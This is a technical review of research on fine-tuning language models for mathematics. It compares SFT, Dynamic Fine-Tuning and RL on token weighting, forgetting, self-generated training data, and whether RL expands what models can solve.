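| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

Without its implicit inverse-probability weight, SFT would almost ignore a token that the model gives a 1% probability. With the weight, it pushes the token's score up nearly as hard as it can. Yongliang Wu and colleagues argue that the gradient becomes excessively large for improbable targets and makes training unstable. The gradient does become very large with respect to the token's probability, but its size with respect to the token's score never exceeds 1.

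Their correction, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token. The program treats this multiplier as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the multiplier cancels the implicit weight and leaves the push in the third column. The change takes one line of code. DFT weights each token separately because the probability of a whole solution is too small to use reliably as a multiplier.

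### What the correction gains

Yongliang Wu and colleagues trained several models on 100,000 problems from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of mathematics problems with worked solutions.

| Average over five mathematics tests (%) | Untrained | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |

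SFT improved these averages but sometimes lowered scores on the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 6.7% before fine-tuning, 2.5% after SFT and 8.6% after DFT. DFT also beat SFT at all four learning rates that the researchers tried on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so a badly chosen learning rate does not explain the difference.

Later tests were less favourable to DFT. In *Towards On-Policy SFT*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with SFT and with DFT on solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. The model's average score on three sets of competition problems rose from 22.1% to 23.9% with SFT but fell to 17.1% with DFT.

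DFT also makes a model's answers less varied. In *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured average single-attempt score and pass@8 on five mathematics tests.

| Pass@1 / pass@8 (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.7 / 61.1 | 42.7 / 63.3 |
| SFT | 33.9 / 57.5 | 36.4 / 56.3 |
| DFT | 35.9 / 49.8 | 42.1 / 58.5 |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, DFT made a typical attempt slightly better but cut pass@8 by 11 points. Hu and colleagues trace this to a feedback loop. If each round of training reached its optimum, a token's new probability would be proportional to its old probability times its frequency in the data. Suppose the data use one phrase 60% of the time and another 40%, and the model starts with no preference. SFT would settle at those percentages. With DFT, the ratio of the first phrase's probability to the second's would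 grow by a factor of 1.5 each round, so after ten rounds the first phrase would have a probability of about 98%. Real training takes much smaller steps, but Hu and colleagues observed DFT's probabilities sharpening quickly.

They also found that DFT moved the model further from its starting point than SFT did, as measured by KL divergence. This complicates the third view because DFT often produces a better model than SFT, so the distance a model moves can't be the only thing that matters.

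### Unfamiliar tokens that carry new content

DFT gives a token at 1% a weight of 0.01, whether that token is an odd choice of word or the step the model was missing. *InfoSFT* (2026) raises this objection in general, and *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) raises it for medical text, where a token may be improbable because the text is dense with unfamiliar content. In *PriFT* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues tracked individual tokens during training and found that DFT quickly drove many of the likely ones close to a probability of 1, while many unlikely ones stayed near zero.

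Yongliang Wu and colleagues found that the tokens with the lowest probabilities after DFT were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. If those are the tokens that DFT leaves unlearned, the model loses little. But a rare token that begins a new idea could matter a lot and still hardly show up in such a count. The researchers say that ordinary SFT may remain better for teaching facts.

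The balance seems to depend on what the model already knows. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared training losses on eight models and 27 benchmarks in seven domains. Losses that give less weight to improbable tokens worked better where the model was already strong, and the ordinary SFT loss worked better where it was weak. In between, neither was consistently better. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a related pattern on synthetic tasks, where DFT can beat SFT when the data are too hard for the number of examples but fits highly complex data poorly. An expert solution to a problem the model has never solved falls between the strong and weak cases, because the model may be strong at mathematics in general but weak at the step it would learn from the solution.

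Several later methods try to keep DFT's benefits without the feedback loop. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, add a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. *PriFT* takes the weights from a frozen copy of the starting model, so they stay fixed during training. Hu and colleagues also use a frozen copy, but give it the correct final answer. Suppose the starting model gives a substitution a probability of 5%, but 40% when given the answer. The token's weight then rises from 0.05 to 0.40. By Bayes' rule, making the substitution also raises the model's probability of the correct answer eightfold, so an unfamiliar step can get more weight if it makes the correct answer more likely.

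On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this method reached 42.7% on single attempts and 64.7% on pass@8, compared with 38.7% and 59.8% for *PriFT*. But on Qwen3-8B-Base, the basic version did slightly worse than *PriFT*, and only a variant that compares tokens within each solution did better than *PriFT*.

### Weighting tokens by how well they fit the model

A low probability does not always mean that a token is out of character for a model. If a model is choosing among 100 equally good words, even its own choice has a probability of only 1%. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare a token's log-probability with the model's entropy $H$ at that position:

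$$\varphi = \log p + H$$

The average of $\varphi$ is zero for tokens the model samples itself, and a very negative value marks a token the model was unlikely to choose. The paper's method, In-Distribution Fine-Tuning (IDFT), weights each token by $p^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma = e^{-\varphi}$.

| Target token | $\varphi$ | DFT weight | IDFT weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, with the rest spread evenly over 50 tokens | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
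| 1%, one of 100 equally likely tokens | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1%, where the model gives 99% to another token | −4.5 | 0.01 | practically 0 |

IDFT is therefore harsher than DFT when the expert does something unexpected and the model was confident of something else, which is the case that most worries DFT's critics. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that some of these tokens are worth learning. They dropped every token whose $\varphi$ was below a cutoff, instead of weighting tokens smoothly. Lowering the cutoff from −1 to −5, which added moderately surprising tokens, raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on six tests from 55.7% to 59.1%. Lowering it further to −10, which added the most surprising tokens, reduced the average to 52.5%.

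IDFT outperformed SFT and DFT on mathematics when Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on NuminaMath. With models that had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length, they found that they had to change the text as well as the loss. Each model tried every problem once, and the researchers kept its solution if it was correct. Otherwise, they rewrote DeepSeek-R1's solution by combining the probabilities of two copies of the model, only one of which could see that solution. The copy without the solution had more influence where the copy with it was unsure what to write next.

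| Competition mathematics (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.1 | 33.5 | 43.6 |
| SFT on R1's solutions | 23.9 | 30.1 | 39.4 |
| DFT on R1's solutions | 17.1 | 30.2 | 39.5 |
| SFT on own and rewritten solutions | 25.5 | 36.6 | 44.6 |
| IDFT on own and rewritten solutions | 27.4 | 36.2 | 43.8 |

R1's solutions helped the base model but harmed the other two, even at the best learning rate found for each method. When the text was closer to the model's own, ordinary SFT did slightly better than IDFT on the two tuned models. The result in the last column is somewhat puzzling because that model had already learned from R1's solutions, as its name indicates, so more of them should not have been very unfamiliar.

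### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities during new training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a measurement that predicts how much a model will forget. Using different settings of SFT and RL, they trained dozens of models from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and from a robot-control model on picking up a can. They then tested the models on unrelated tasks. When RL and SFT did equally well on the new task, RL had left the older abilities nearly unchanged, while SFT had reduced them. The difference was greatest in mathematics. The RL runs included no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a penalty can't explain the difference.

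To study this more closely, Shenfeld and colleagues built a task small enough that they could train a network on it to completion many times. They trained a three-layer network on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, then trained it further on digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit, and likewise for odd digits. They measured forgetting by testing the network's accuracy on clothing.

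Many networks can do this task perfectly. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the starting network gives 45% to "4", 12% to "8", 3% to "0" and 40% to odd digits. The nearest perfect network drops the odd digits and scales up the rest, to 75%, 20% and 5%. Labelling every even digit "0" is just as correct, but a network trained on those labels has to raise "0" from 3% to 100%. SFT makes whatever change the labels require. RL only reinforces correct answers that the network already gives, so it tends towards the nearby solution.

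Forgetting closely followed $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \| \pi)$, averaged over inputs from the new task, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ is the trained model. A single curve predicting forgetting from this KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation across SFT and RL. Measures of how far the network's weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%. For the language models, the KL curve accounted for 71%.

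Shenfeld and colleagues then ran SFT on labels chosen to be correct and as close as possible to the starting network's answers. The resulting network forgot less than the one trained with RL. In another test, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting. Forgetting therefore seems to depend on the target the network is trained toward, and RL's advantage is that it finds a nearby target without anyone having to specify one.

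Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own answers and lowers the probability of wrong ones. Either difference could explain this, so Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training objectives on the chemistry questions to separate their effects.

| Objective | Who writes the answers | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, a common form of RL | the model in training | yes | little |
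| 1–0 Reinforce | the model in training | no | little |
| SimPO | an outside source | yes | more |
| SFT | an outside source | no | more |

1–0 Reinforce is SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new answers sampled throughout training. It behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO behaved like SFT, which suggests that the important difference is where the answers come from. This evidence comes from one task and one small model, and SimPO's wrong answers came from another model, so they may not have been mistakes the trained model would make.

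*RL's Razor* measures the loss of abilities unrelated to the new task, whereas Qwen3-4B-Instruct got worse at contest mathematics after training on hard mathematics problems. The same mechanism could cause both losses if learning an expert's way of writing solutions disrupts the model's own way of solving problems, but the paper's experiments don't test that.

### Why concentrating can preserve more than spreading

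Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar contrast in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their SFT data were correct answers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general-knowledge questions with SFT raised its score on those questions by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5. RL raised the score by 14.6 points without lowering the average on other tasks. Removing RL's KL penalty made little difference in most cases.

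The usual account of the two KL divergences implies that SFT should preserve old abilities better than RL, because SFT minimizes forward KL, which spreads probability, while RL minimizes reverse KL, which concentrates it. Chen and colleagues use a simulation to explain why results differ from this expectation, with bell curves representing old abilities and a new task.

In the simplest version, the model is a single bell curve that starts over the old abilities and has to move to the new task. By the time its overlap with the new task had grown by 0.9, its overlap with the old abilities had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL, which is SFT's objective, and by 0.70 under reverse KL. With a single curve, SFT's objective therefore preserves slightly more of the old abilities, as the usual account predicts.

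The outcome changes when the model's distribution has two humps, a large one over the old abilities and a small one some distance from the new task. Forward KL uses examples from the new task, to which the model assigns little probability. It stretched the small hump towards those examples and took probability from the large one to cover the gap, so the model's overlap with the old abilities fell by 0.12. Reverse KL uses examples from the model, and it moved the small hump to the new task while leaving the large one mostly in place. Chen and colleagues argue that language models are more like the two-hump version because they can already do many things.

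In the simulation, reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the small hump started further from the new task. An expert solution that the model would almost never write corresponds to this more distant case, so RL's protection against forgetting may be weakest on such solutions.

### Why answers sampled once were not enough

If unfamiliar text is the problem, training a model on its own correct answers should not harm its other abilities. Chen and colleagues tested this by sampling answers from the starting model, keeping the correct ones and running SFT on them for two epochs. The table shows how much worse two small models did on other tasks after training on the general-knowledge questions.

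| Average loss on other tasks (points) | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the larger model's answers | 28.9 | 11.9 |
| SFT on the model's own answers, sampled once | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| RL | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Here the models forgot even more when they learned from their own answers, except on instruction following, where they forgot less. Thinking Machines saw something similar when they ran SFT on Qwen3-32B with its own answers. The model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate they tried. They suggest that the problem starts with random variation in the answers. A model that writes "so" and "hence" equally often might write "so" in seven answers out of ten. SFT on those answers makes "so" more likely. The remaining stored answers then come from an older version of the model, and the mismatch grows as training continues.

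Sampling new answers during training keeps the text close to what the current model would write. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5 models write new answers at the start of each epoch, SFT on those answers was at least as accurate as SFT on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. This takes less compute than RL's constant sampling. SFT on answers saved from throughout an RL run also caused less forgetting, perhaps because those answers changed gradually from what the starting model would write to what the trained one would.

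These experiments only partly support the link between forgetting and KL. Across models, methods and tasks, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between the two, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. In the table above, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct moved less in KL when trained on its own answers than when trained on the larger model's (39 against 48), yet it forgot more. KL distinguishes RL from SFT quite well, but it is a weaker guide to which kind of SFT will cause more forgetting.

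### Improbable tokens in human answers

Human answers contain more improbable tokens than a model's own. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) measured the perplexity of three kinds of answer under Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Average perplexity | MBPP (short Python programs) | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 4.83 | 2.45 |
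| Human answers, rephrased by the model | 1.69 | 2.11 |
| The model's own correct answers | 1.16 | 1.34 |

They then trained on the human answers but left out the loss on every token with a perplexity above 2.5, meaning a probability below 40%. These tokens stayed in the context, but the model wasn't trained to produce them. This masked roughly 20% to 24% of tokens. The next table shows changes from the untrained model's scores.

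| Change on trained task / on other tasks (%) | Gemma 2 2B, trained on MBPP | Llama 3 8B, trained on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers | −21.8 / −38.2 | −17.8 / −14.1 |
| The model's own correct answers | +5.7 / −8.1 | +9.6 / +0.3 |
| Human answers, improbable tokens masked | 0.0 / +0.4 | +6.4 / −0.3 |

Training on human answers made both models worse even at the task they were learning, and masking prevented this. For Gemma, masking only the 6% of tokens with a probability below 0.1% reduced the performance drop on other tasks from 38.2% to 2.9%, though the model still got worse at the trained task. So a small number of very improbable tokens may cause much of the forgetting.

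The controls make that conclusion less certain. Masking a random quarter of the tokens also reduced Gemma's loss on other tasks, to 8.6%, and masking the most probable quarter reduced it to 7.9%. Much of the protection therefore didn't depend on which tokens were masked. Masking the improbable ones still worked best, but whether improbability itself causes the harm remains disputed. Masking also left Gemma no better at writing Python than before, so part of the protection came from the model learning very little.

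The learning rate had a large effect too. When Chao-Chung Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the human Python answers at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, it lost 34.7% on other tasks. At 10⁻⁷, it lost only 1.6% and improved slightly at Python. The text was equally improbable in both runs, so much of the damage came from how strongly training pushed the model towards it. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a lower rate reduced forgetting, but the model could not perform as well on the new task as it did with a higher rate, even after more epochs.

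### Restoring what company documents displaced

Sometimes a model has to learn text it could not have written, as when Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on their company documents. They compared training on the documents alone with training on a mixture of 70% documents and 30% chat answers that Qwen3-8B had written. They then used on-policy distillation to try to repair the model trained on the mixture.

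| Model | Questions about the documents (%) | Following instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| After documents only | 43 | 45 |
| After 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| After the mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41 | 83 |

Training on documents alone taught the model the most but nearly halved its score on following instructions. Mixing in chat answers prevented most of that loss, though no proportion prevented all of it. When training was restricted to a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA, the model learned less about the documents and still forgot some of what it could do before.

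To repair the model, Thinking Machines used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, with general chat prompts unrelated to the documents. This restored instruction following almost to its original level. The model also got better at answering questions about the documents, without any further training on them. Apparently, it had already learned some of this information but had trouble using it in its answers.

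The experiment suggests that forgetting need not be permanent if a copy of the earlier model is available. But it concerns facts and general behaviour, not a method of solving problems. If training on expert solutions had made a model worse at mathematics, distilling from the earlier model on mathematics problems might restore its old skill but also undo what it had learned from the expert.

### Can SFT generalise?

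People often sum up the broader dispute with the title of a paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. According to Yongliang Wu and colleagues, the study compared the two methods on tasks with text and images and found that RL handled unfamiliar cases better. It also found that SFT was still needed before RL to stabilize the model's output format.

At least two later papers, *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) and *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), have titles that dispute the general claim. Lin, Wang and colleagues also proposed a way of weighting tokens, which Hu and colleagues tested. On programming tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B scored 59.0% with this weighting, compared with 49.0% for SFT and 52.1% for the untrained model. But on mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 31.8% with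 it, slightly below both ordinary SFT and the untrained model.

The effect of SFT also depends heavily on the data. Yongliang Wu and colleagues found that SFT on 100,000 NuminaMath solutions raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average by about 2 points. SFT on roughly 45,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 raised it by 13 points, nearly as much as DFT had on the NuminaMath data. The R1 run lasted three epochs instead of one, so the data may not explain the whole difference, but both runs used the ordinary SFT loss. The starting model matters too, since training on R1's solutions harmed the instruction-tuned and reasoning models that Zhang and colleagues tested. SFT can teach a base model an ability that it may disrupt in a model that already has it.

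## Self-generated data: how far it goes and what must come from outside

Training on outside text can disrupt what a model already does well. An alternative is to let the model write its own training text and keep only what passes a check. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) argues that this can reduce the need for human solutions. By contrast, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that current RL on a model's own outputs only makes it better at finding solutions it could already reach, and that new ways of reasoning can come from a stronger model's text.

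On both views, training on checked outputs makes a typical attempt more likely to succeed. The views differ on whether it also helps with problems the model almost never solves. If training gradually makes these solvable, a model with a good checker could improve a great deal by itself. Otherwise, someone has to supply what the model is missing.

### Sample, check, keep, retrain

The simplest form of self-training is a loop:

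1. The model samples several solutions to each training problem.
2. A checker compares each final answer with an answer key or, for programming problems, runs the program on test cases.
3. The training program discards the wrong solutions. It usually also limits how many it keeps per problem, so that easy problems don't dominate.
4. SFT trains the model on the solutions that remain.
5. The new model samples solutions to the same problems, and the loop repeats.

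Singh and colleagues show that this loop is a form of RL. If the reward $r$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, each round trains towards

$$q(y \mid x) \propto r(x,y)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The training target is the model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 20% of the time and by geometry 5% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. The target is 80% algebra and 20% geometry. If SFT fits it perfectly, the success rate on this problem rises from 25% to 100%. But the ratio between the two methods stays at four to one, and a third method that the model never sampled gains no probability.

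In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, starting from a few worked examples in its prompt. In a second version of the method, when the model got a problem wrong, they showed it the correct answer, asked it for a justification, and trained it on that justification as though the model had found it unaided.

| GPT-J, accuracy in % | CommonsenseQA (everyday questions) | GSM8K |
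|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| SFT on final answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR, unaided solutions only | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR, with justifications added | 72.5 | 10.7 |

Without the justifications, the model learned addition in stages. It did badly on sums of a given length until it could do sums one digit shorter. It then occasionally got the longer sums right and could learn from those successes. The loop stops making progress when the model solves no new training problems. On GSM8K, the version without justifications was still training on only a quarter of the problems after 36 rounds. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start the loop even on addition.

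In later experiments with stronger models, scores also levelled off, but after fewer rounds. Singh and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 models, sampling 32 solutions to each MATH problem and keeping at most ten. The larger model, PaLM 2-L, reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions gave 40.3%, so repeating the loop helped slightly more than collecting more data at the start. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second lowered test scores while training scores kept rising. The researchers suspect overfitting, since they had only 2,342 APPS problems, compared with 7,500 from MATH.

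Gains also fade when the system trains on labels it chose itself, without an answer key. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 37.1 to 40.3 on mathematics benchmarks by the third round, and the 7-billion-parameter version from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds added little or lowered the score, which they attribute to accumulated label errors.

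Current versions of the loop often let the model revise its work. *AuXSpec* (2026) trains Qwen3.8-27B to turn descriptions of programming problems into formal specifications that a computer can check. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a draft and repaired it up to 8 or 16 times, using compiler error messages and objections from a language-model judge. In the first round, 2,268 of 5,239 attempts passed, but only 685 of those did so without repairs. Most of the successes therefore depended on detailed feedback from outside the model, even though the model wrote all the text. About a third of the SFT examples came from this loop, and the rest came from a separate data pipeline.

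### Early comparisons with human solutions

Neither of the early papers settles how self-written solutions compare with expert ones. The accuracy figures for STaR don't include a model trained on human worked solutions. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations of everyday questions, and the workers were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's explanations to human ones. However, the human explanations were also crowdsourced, and the researchers take the result as a sign that good explanations are hard to get from people.

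Singh and colleagues ran a fairer test. They took the roughly 5,000 MATH problems that PaLM 2-L had solved correctly at least once, and trained it on either one human solution or one of its own solutions to each problem. The model learned more from its own solutions. They suggest this was because those solutions were closer to its distribution, which fits the later finding by Ren and colleagues that Mistral-7B learned better from familiar wording.

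The test left out about a third of the 7,500 training problems because the model had never solved them, and those are the problems on which a human solution had the most to add. The test therefore shows that a model's own solution can be better training data than a human one when the model has solved the problem, but it doesn't address what to do when the model hasn't.

### What wrong answers are worth

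The basic loop discards every wrong solution, although most samples on a hard problem are wrong. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) measured what correct and incorrect samples each contribute.

Setlur and colleagues had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, with solutions, and fine-tuned DeepSeekMath-7B on between 8,000 and 128,000 of them. Then they had the fine-tuned model solve the same problems, kept up to four different correct solutions to each, and trained the original model on those instead. This worked about as well as training on twice as many problems with GPT-4 and Gemini solutions. The self-written solutions were more probable under the original model, and Setlur and colleagues argue that this made the model less likely to memorise them.

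Doubling the data reduces errors only modestly. In the experiments, the error rate after SFT fell roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of training problems. Doubling $D$ would cut an error rate of 25% on GSM8K to 22.5%, and one of 58% on MATH to 56%. The self-written solutions also had some outside influence, because the model that wrote them had first learned from GPT-4 and Gemini.

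Adding more self-written solutions to the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made the model worse. The checker tests only the final answer, so it accepts solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong or irrelevant step. Training on thousands of these teaches the model the bad steps too.

Training on incorrect solutions can fix this if it penalises the step that went wrong. If only the seventh of ten steps is wrong, lowering the probability of the whole solution also discourages the six sound steps before it. Setlur and colleagues found that the standard method, which contrasts whole correct and incorrect solutions, improved little with more problems. They instead looked for the first step after which the model's continuations tended to fail, cut the solution off there, and trained the model to prefer a correct solution to the truncated one. This helped about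 as much as having eight times as many problems. By the same curves, that would reduce the error rate from 25% to about 18% on GSM8K and from 58% to about 52% on MATH.

Finding the bad step takes no human work, because the model continues from each step several times and the checker counts the successes. This works only if some continuations succeed.

### Why checking can be easier than writing

A model can learn from text it wrote itself, even though sampling from a model cannot create information that wasn't already in the model or its data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* raises this information-theoretic puzzle and answers that for many tasks a good checker is much simpler than a good writer, a difference known as the generation-verification gap.

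For example, checking that a rectangle with perimeter 230 and area 3,196 has sides of 68 and 47 takes one addition and one multiplication. Finding those sides requires setting up and solving a quadratic. The same check works for every rectangle, and it is easier to learn than the calculation that finds the sides.

The amount of data needed to pick out the right candidate tends to grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If there are 1,000 plausible checkers and a million plausible policies, picking out the right checker takes about half as much data as picking out the right policy. RL can then search for a policy that satisfies the checker, which takes computation but no further examples.

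*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tests this on summarising, where the checker is a reward model that must be learned from human preferences. The experiments started from Pythia, a family of small open models, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). GPT-4o judged how often each model's summaries beat human-written ones.

| Training of the 1.4-billion-parameter model | Wins against human summaries (%) |
|---|---|
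| SFT only | 26.2 |
| Direct training on the preferences | 49.7 |
| The same, for twice as long | 52.2 |
| Reward model first, then training on the model's own ranked samples | 56.1 |

All three kinds of preference training used the same human preferences and the same loss, and the reward model was essentially the same size as the model it trained. The paper proves that, under idealised assumptions, using a reward model of equal complexity should make no difference. After finding evidence against several other explanations, it attributes the gain to the checker being simpler to learn. Summarising is quite different from mathematics, but the paper predicts that similar arguments will hold there.

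Mathematics problems with an answer key don't need a learned checker. Each mark based on the key supplies information from outside the model, and it supplies more when the mark is harder to predict. If the model is right half the time, each mark carries one bit. If it is right once in a thousand tries, a mark carries about 0.01 bits on average, because nearly every mark is "wrong".

### When no sample is correct

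In common forms of RL, a group of rollouts produces no update if none of them reaches a correct answer. If each rollout succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all 16 rollouts in a group fail is $(1-p)^{16}$.

| Success rate per rollout | Groups of 16 with no correct answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% |
| 1% | 85.1% |
| 0.1% | 98.4% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% |

At a success rate of one in a thousand, training needs about 63 groups, or 1,000 rollouts, to produce one group the model can learn from. The self-training loop has the same problem, since it would have nothing to keep. Practice on easier problems can still raise the success rate, as it did when GPT-J learned to add. Larger groups also help, but they need compute in proportion to their size.

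Another approach is to reward partial success. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried this with Manufactoria, a puzzle game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote no fully correct program in 128 attempts per puzzle, and RL that rewarded only fully correct programs made no progress.

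The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of test cases that each program passed. This helped for about 100 steps before levelling off. Some programs were now fully correct, though less than 1%, so the researchers switched back to rewarding only fully correct programs. Little seemed to happen for about another 450 steps. Then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%, including on puzzles outside the training set.

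A model can therefore go from never solving a kind of problem to almost always solving it without seeing a single solution. But it needed more outside information than a mark of right or wrong, and the test cases provided this by giving partial credit. Sun and colleagues note that mathematics has no equally easy source of partial credit, since grading intermediate steps takes a lot of work. Showing the model part of an expert solution is another way to get a first success.

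### Does RL extend what a model can solve?

Yue and colleagues studied ordinary RL, which gives no partial credit. They compared models before and after RL by pass@$k$, often with $k$ in the hundreds. An example with two problems shows how RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256.

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
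| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The results resembled this example, though with much smaller losses. The models were Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, tested on six sets of mathematics problems. After RL they did better on single attempts, but the untrained models matched and then outperformed them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems at $k$ = 128. The pattern was the same on programming and visual problems.

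Lucky guesses don't explain the base model's correct answers. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the 25 GSM8K problems it solved least often, and found valid reasoning for 24 of them. In programming, a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Yue and colleagues also found that solutions written after RL had low perplexity under the base model, which means that model could easily have written them, though the check covered only two contest problems.

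*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. When the model always chose its most probable token, it failed 29 GSM8K problems before RL that it solved afterward. When it sampled instead, the model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, even before RL. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internals and concluded that RL had changed their outputs but not how they internally represent arithmetic errors.

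This loss of range does not appear in every experiment. Singh and colleagues found that self-training raised PaLM 2-L's pass@k at every $k$ they tested. Each round restarted from the original model and used up to ten different solutions per problem, which may have preserved more variety. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, RL alone also raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's pass@16 on both contests.

The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that a fall in pass@256 doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* points out that one success in eight rollouts suggests a success rate of around 12.5%, which already puts pass@256 at practically 100%. More training on such a problem can't improve that figure, but it keeps narrowing the model's output, so the model may become unable to solve other problems. For example, between the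 fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Updating the model only on problems with no correct rollout raised its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the untrained model's. With no correct answer to reinforce, these updates can only make wrong answers less likely. That requires a form of RL that penalizes each wrong answer outright instead of comparing it with the group's average. The zero-update problem is therefore specific to RL methods that use this comparison, which are common.

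Counting gains and losses separately is more informative. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* recommends reporting which problems the model could solve before RL but not after. Its method improved results mostly by preventing such losses, though it was tested on only one model family.

### New abilities from old steps

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. It solves the whole problem 0.03% of the time, so 16 rollouts will almost never include a success. If RL on single steps raises each to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 59% of the time, even though it could already do every step some of the time before the training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL creates new abilities in roughly this way.

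The calculation assumes that a model that has learned the steps will also combine them, but models often don't. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models by RL on separate mathematical skills. They often scored above 69% on each skill but mostly failed on problems that required combining two, and they scored close to zero in most tests that required a new kind of strategy. Sun and colleagues found that their models could handle harder and recombined versions of familiar tasks but, like *OMEGA*'s, did badly when a task required a different approach.

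*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests that a little outside help may be enough. Its problems are chains of short calculations, each using the result of the one before. When the SFT data included chains of two, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without any chains in the SFT data, RL did not improve performance on the longer ones, even though the model could do each calculation separately. The paper notes that another group found RL could teach models to combine skills, so the need for examples may depend on the task.

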